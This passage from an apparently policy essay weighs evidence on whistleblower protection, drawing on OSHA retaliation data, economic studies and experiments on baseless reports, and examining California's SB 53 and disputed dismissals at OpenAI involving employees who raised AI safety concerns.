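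| Withdrawn | 562 (15.4%) | 83 (10.3%) |
| Moved to federal court | 42 (1.2%) | 89 (11.1%) |
| Total | 3,649 | 803 |

According to Safety News Alert, OSHA uses "settled other" for settlements reached after a case was referred to another authority. Sarbanes-Oxley lets employees move a delayed case to court, but the workplace-safety law behind most of OSHA's cases does not, which explains much of the difference between the columns.

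OSHA rarely finds in an employee's favor, and does so less often than it used to. Between fiscal 2008 and 2018 it decided 30,485 cases and found merit in 559, or 1.8 percent. In 2023 the share was a third of that. Settlements of both kinds made up 23 percent of cases in the earlier period and 24 percent in 2023. Strong cases probably settle before investigators reach a finding, since a company that expects to lose has good reason to pay first.

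### Why a dismissed complaint is not proof of bad faith

OSHA dismisses nearly 100 retaliation complaints for each one it upholds, but this ratio is very weak evidence about the quality of safety reports. The agency decides whether the employer unlawfully punished the employee, and usually not whether her original warning was true. A worker who is wrong about why she lost her job may still have been right that a machine was dangerous.

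Dismissed complaints don't reveal much about workers' honesty either. OSHA may dismiss a complaint because the worker missed the deadline, which is only 30 days under the main workplace-safety law, or because she can't show that the manager who fired her knew about her report. It must also dismiss the complaint if the employer proves that it would have fired her anyway. In each case, the worker may sincerely believe that her employer retaliated, and she may be right.

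In the earlier example of a manager who had to cut four of twelve evaluators, the evaluator who had filed a report lost her job in 47 cases, and 20 of those were retaliation. If she had no evidence beyond being selected for the cut, an investigator would be right to reject her claim, because retaliation was less likely than not. Rejecting all 47 claims would turn away 20 people whose managers had punished them, along with 27 who were mistaken but not lying.

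Poor investigations add to the uncertainty. The Labor Department's inspector general reviewed a year of OSHA cases ending in October 2009 and found that about 80 percent of the investigations failed at least one of eight essential requirements, according to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA’s whistleblower program*. OSHA may have improved since then. In 2020 the National Employment Law Project (NELP), a workers' advocacy group, examined 1,744 Covid-19 retaliation complaints and found that OSHA had dismissed or closed 54 percent without investigating them.

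The agency's whistleblower staff also fell from the equivalent of 145 full-time employees in fiscal 2023 to 114 in 2026. The agency has asked Congress to let it move enforcement of every whistleblower law except its own workplace-safety law to a new Office of Civil Rights, partly because the other cases slow it down. If Congress agrees and also passes the AI bill, AI employees would probably send their complaints to an office with little experience handling them.

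Settlements and withdrawals are poor measures of a claim's merit. A company may settle just to avoid a trial, and an employee may withdraw because her claim was weak, she found another job, or she ran out of patience.

Complaint figures cannot show how common retaliation is among people who report. Suppose 1,000 employees report dangers and their companies retaliate against 50 of them, 40 of whom complain to OSHA. Another 60 lose their jobs for unrelated reasons, suspect retaliation and complain too. OSHA would receive 100 complaints, 60 of them mistaken, and the rate of retaliation would be 5 percent. If 10,000 employees had reported and everything else had stayed the same, OSHA would receive the same 100 complaints, but the rate would be 0.5 percent.

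### Does less fear bring worse reports?

Since the complaint figures cannot separate weak claims from strong ones, some researchers have studied how reporting changes when employees have more or less to lose by it. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in unemployment benefits, which reduce the financial loss from losing a job. After the increases, employees filed more workplace-safety complaints with the regulator, and there were more violations and penalties. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation seemed more likely, judging by weak employee relations, internal controls and monitoring.

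*The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing* estimates in its abstract that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9 percent. This figure is extrapolated from the effect of benefits. No real law is that effective, including SB 53, which helps an employee only after she finds a lawyer and persuades a judge.

The rise in violations suggests that many of the extra complaints were justified. It doesn't show that the average complaint was as likely to be justified as before, since more complaints can lead to more inspections, and inspectors may find violations that nobody had reported. But the study is good evidence that fear of dismissal keeps some accurate reports from regulators.

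The evidence from unemployment benefits is weaker on the layoff problem. A worker who loses her job can usually claim benefits whether or not she has reported a danger, so higher benefits give her no reason to invent a report. Whistleblower protection does, because she gets it only by reporting. Unemployment benefits also replace so little of an AI engineer's pay that an increase would hardly affect her decision whether to report.

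### Do rewards bring worse reports?

Dey and colleagues tested whether larger rewards attract worse claims. Three federal appeals court decisions, made at different times, had increased what whistleblowers could expect to gain from a False Claims Act lawsuit. Each decision applied only to courts in its own region, so the researchers could compare the change there with the change elsewhere over the same period. Their data covered more than 5,000 lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012.

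Courts in the affected regions received 6.9 percent more lawsuits. The Justice Department, which examines each lawsuit before deciding whether to join it, spent 36.5 percent longer on the average case. The share of cases it joined rose by 3.2 percent and the share that settled by 3 percent. If the larger rewards had mostly attracted worthless claims, both shares should have fallen. Employees were also no less likely to report the problem internally before suing.

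The settlement figure is the weaker evidence, because one of the court decisions gave whistleblowers more bargaining power, which could have raised the number of settlements even if the claims were no better. The Justice Department's decisions to join cases are more convincing, since government lawyers have little reason to spend years on a case they expect to lose.

These results should ease the fear that money corrupts whistleblowing, but they don't settle the objection to job protection. Under the False Claims Act, a whistleblower is paid only if the government recovers money, so a baseless lawsuit brings her nothing except legal costs. By contrast, an employee who reports a danger under SB 53 can benefit even if it turns out not to exist, as long as she had reasonable cause to believe in it. For example, she may keep her job for a few more months or leave with a larger settlement.

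### Weak performers in the laboratory

*Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) reports the most direct test of the layoff objection, an economics experiment in which volunteers played an employer, an employee and a prosecutor. The employer could break the rules and could dismiss the employee. The employee could report the employer, truthfully or not, and the prosecutor decided whether to investigate. Some employees had low productivity, which gave the employer a reason to dismiss them whether or not they reported anything. The versions of the game differed in when employees were protected: never, whenever they filed a report, only if the report led to an investigation, or only if the investigation confirmed the misconduct.

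When filing a report was enough to gain protection, employees reported more real misconduct than they did without protection. But low-productivity employees also filed baseless reports to avoid dismissal, as employers' lawyers say they do in real companies. Prosecutors then became less willing to act on reports, because each one was weaker evidence of misconduct. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, protection did not reduce misconduct by employers.

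That last effect would be serious in AI safety, where officials may have to act quickly on a warning. Beri and Baker report that the Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024 and paid awards to 47 people. The tips that earned no award were not necessarily dishonest, but someone had to read them. A state office with a few specialists could struggle to find one good report among hundreds of precautionary ones.

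The version in which protection depended on a confirmed report produced far fewer baseless reports and less misconduct than the version in which filing was enough. Employees were still more willing to report real misconduct than they were without protection. This is the best evidence for making employees prove more before they get protection. But an investigation in the game could establish whether the employer had misbehaved, whereas experts may disagree for years about whether a skipped weapons test created a catastrophic risk. An engineer who had to wait for an official verdict would also have no protection during the weeks when she was most likely to lose her job.

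The experiment probably exaggerates the misuse that SB 53 would allow. Mechtenberg and colleagues assumed that every report met the standard of reasonable belief, so the game left out the law's main filter. In the game, an employer could not dismiss a protected employee, but under SB 53 an AI company can if it proves that it would have done so without her report. A real employee also has to pay a lawyer and may damage her reputation in a small industry. The experiment shows that weak performers respond to the incentive, but not how many AI employees would.

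### What is known at AI companies

The public record on AI is mainly two disputed dismissals, both at OpenAI. Leopold Aschenbrenner says the company fired him in 2024 over a memo he wrote about security, while the company says it fired him over a leak. OpenAI accused a safety executive it dismissed in January 2026 of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. She had opposed an "adult mode" product, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report that Sayidali and colleagues cite.

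In each dispute, both accounts could be partly true. SB 53's burden of proof can deal with such mixed cases, but it took effect too late to apply to Aschenbrenner.

The executive's case came after the law took effect, but the law might not have covered her. Her reported concerns were about child safety, and harm that reaches children one at a time is unlikely to count as a catastrophic risk. If she worked in California and reasonably believed that the launch would break a law, section 1102.5 would be a better basis for a claim. It would also give her the 90-day presumption of retaliation, since OpenAI fired her within weeks of her objections. OpenAI's strongest evidence would be a complaint that the male colleague made before she objected.

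Two disputes can't show whether AI companies often retaliate. Nobody outside the companies knows how many employees raised concerns and kept their jobs, or how many lost them and signed confidential settlements. Arbitration keeps other disputes private. The two disputes are no better as evidence of misuse, because no court has ruled on either dismissal and neither employee is known to have filed a report to avoid a layoff.

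Starting in 2027, California's Attorney General will publish annual summaries of covered employees' reports under SB 53, but these will not include how many reports employees made through their companies' internal channels.

A small number of reports in the first summary would be hard to interpret. It could mean that companies are following their frameworks, or that employees are afraid, haven't heard of the law or aren't covered by it. In *California's hi-tech whistleblower law falling short*, Khalid (March 2026) reported that internet freedom advocates believed legislators had weakened SB 53 so much that it no longer protected whistleblowers effectively. A small number of reports would be consistent with that criticism but would not prove it.

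In 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, issued an alert inviting workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies through a confidential online portal. She cited risks to cybersecurity, the economy and public safety. According to a Mondaq article advising AI companies, her office can act on tips under the state's data security law and the federal computer fraud law, and will be able to use the RAISE Act from January 2027. The article predicts that the alert will lead to more whistleblowing and says companies should expect concerns to reach her office "whether well-founded or not".

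An increase in tips would show that more people were willing to write to the attorney general, but not how many of them were right. An engineer who uses the portal without first trying to tell her employer may lose section 740's protection against being dismissed for it, unless one of the section's exceptions applies.
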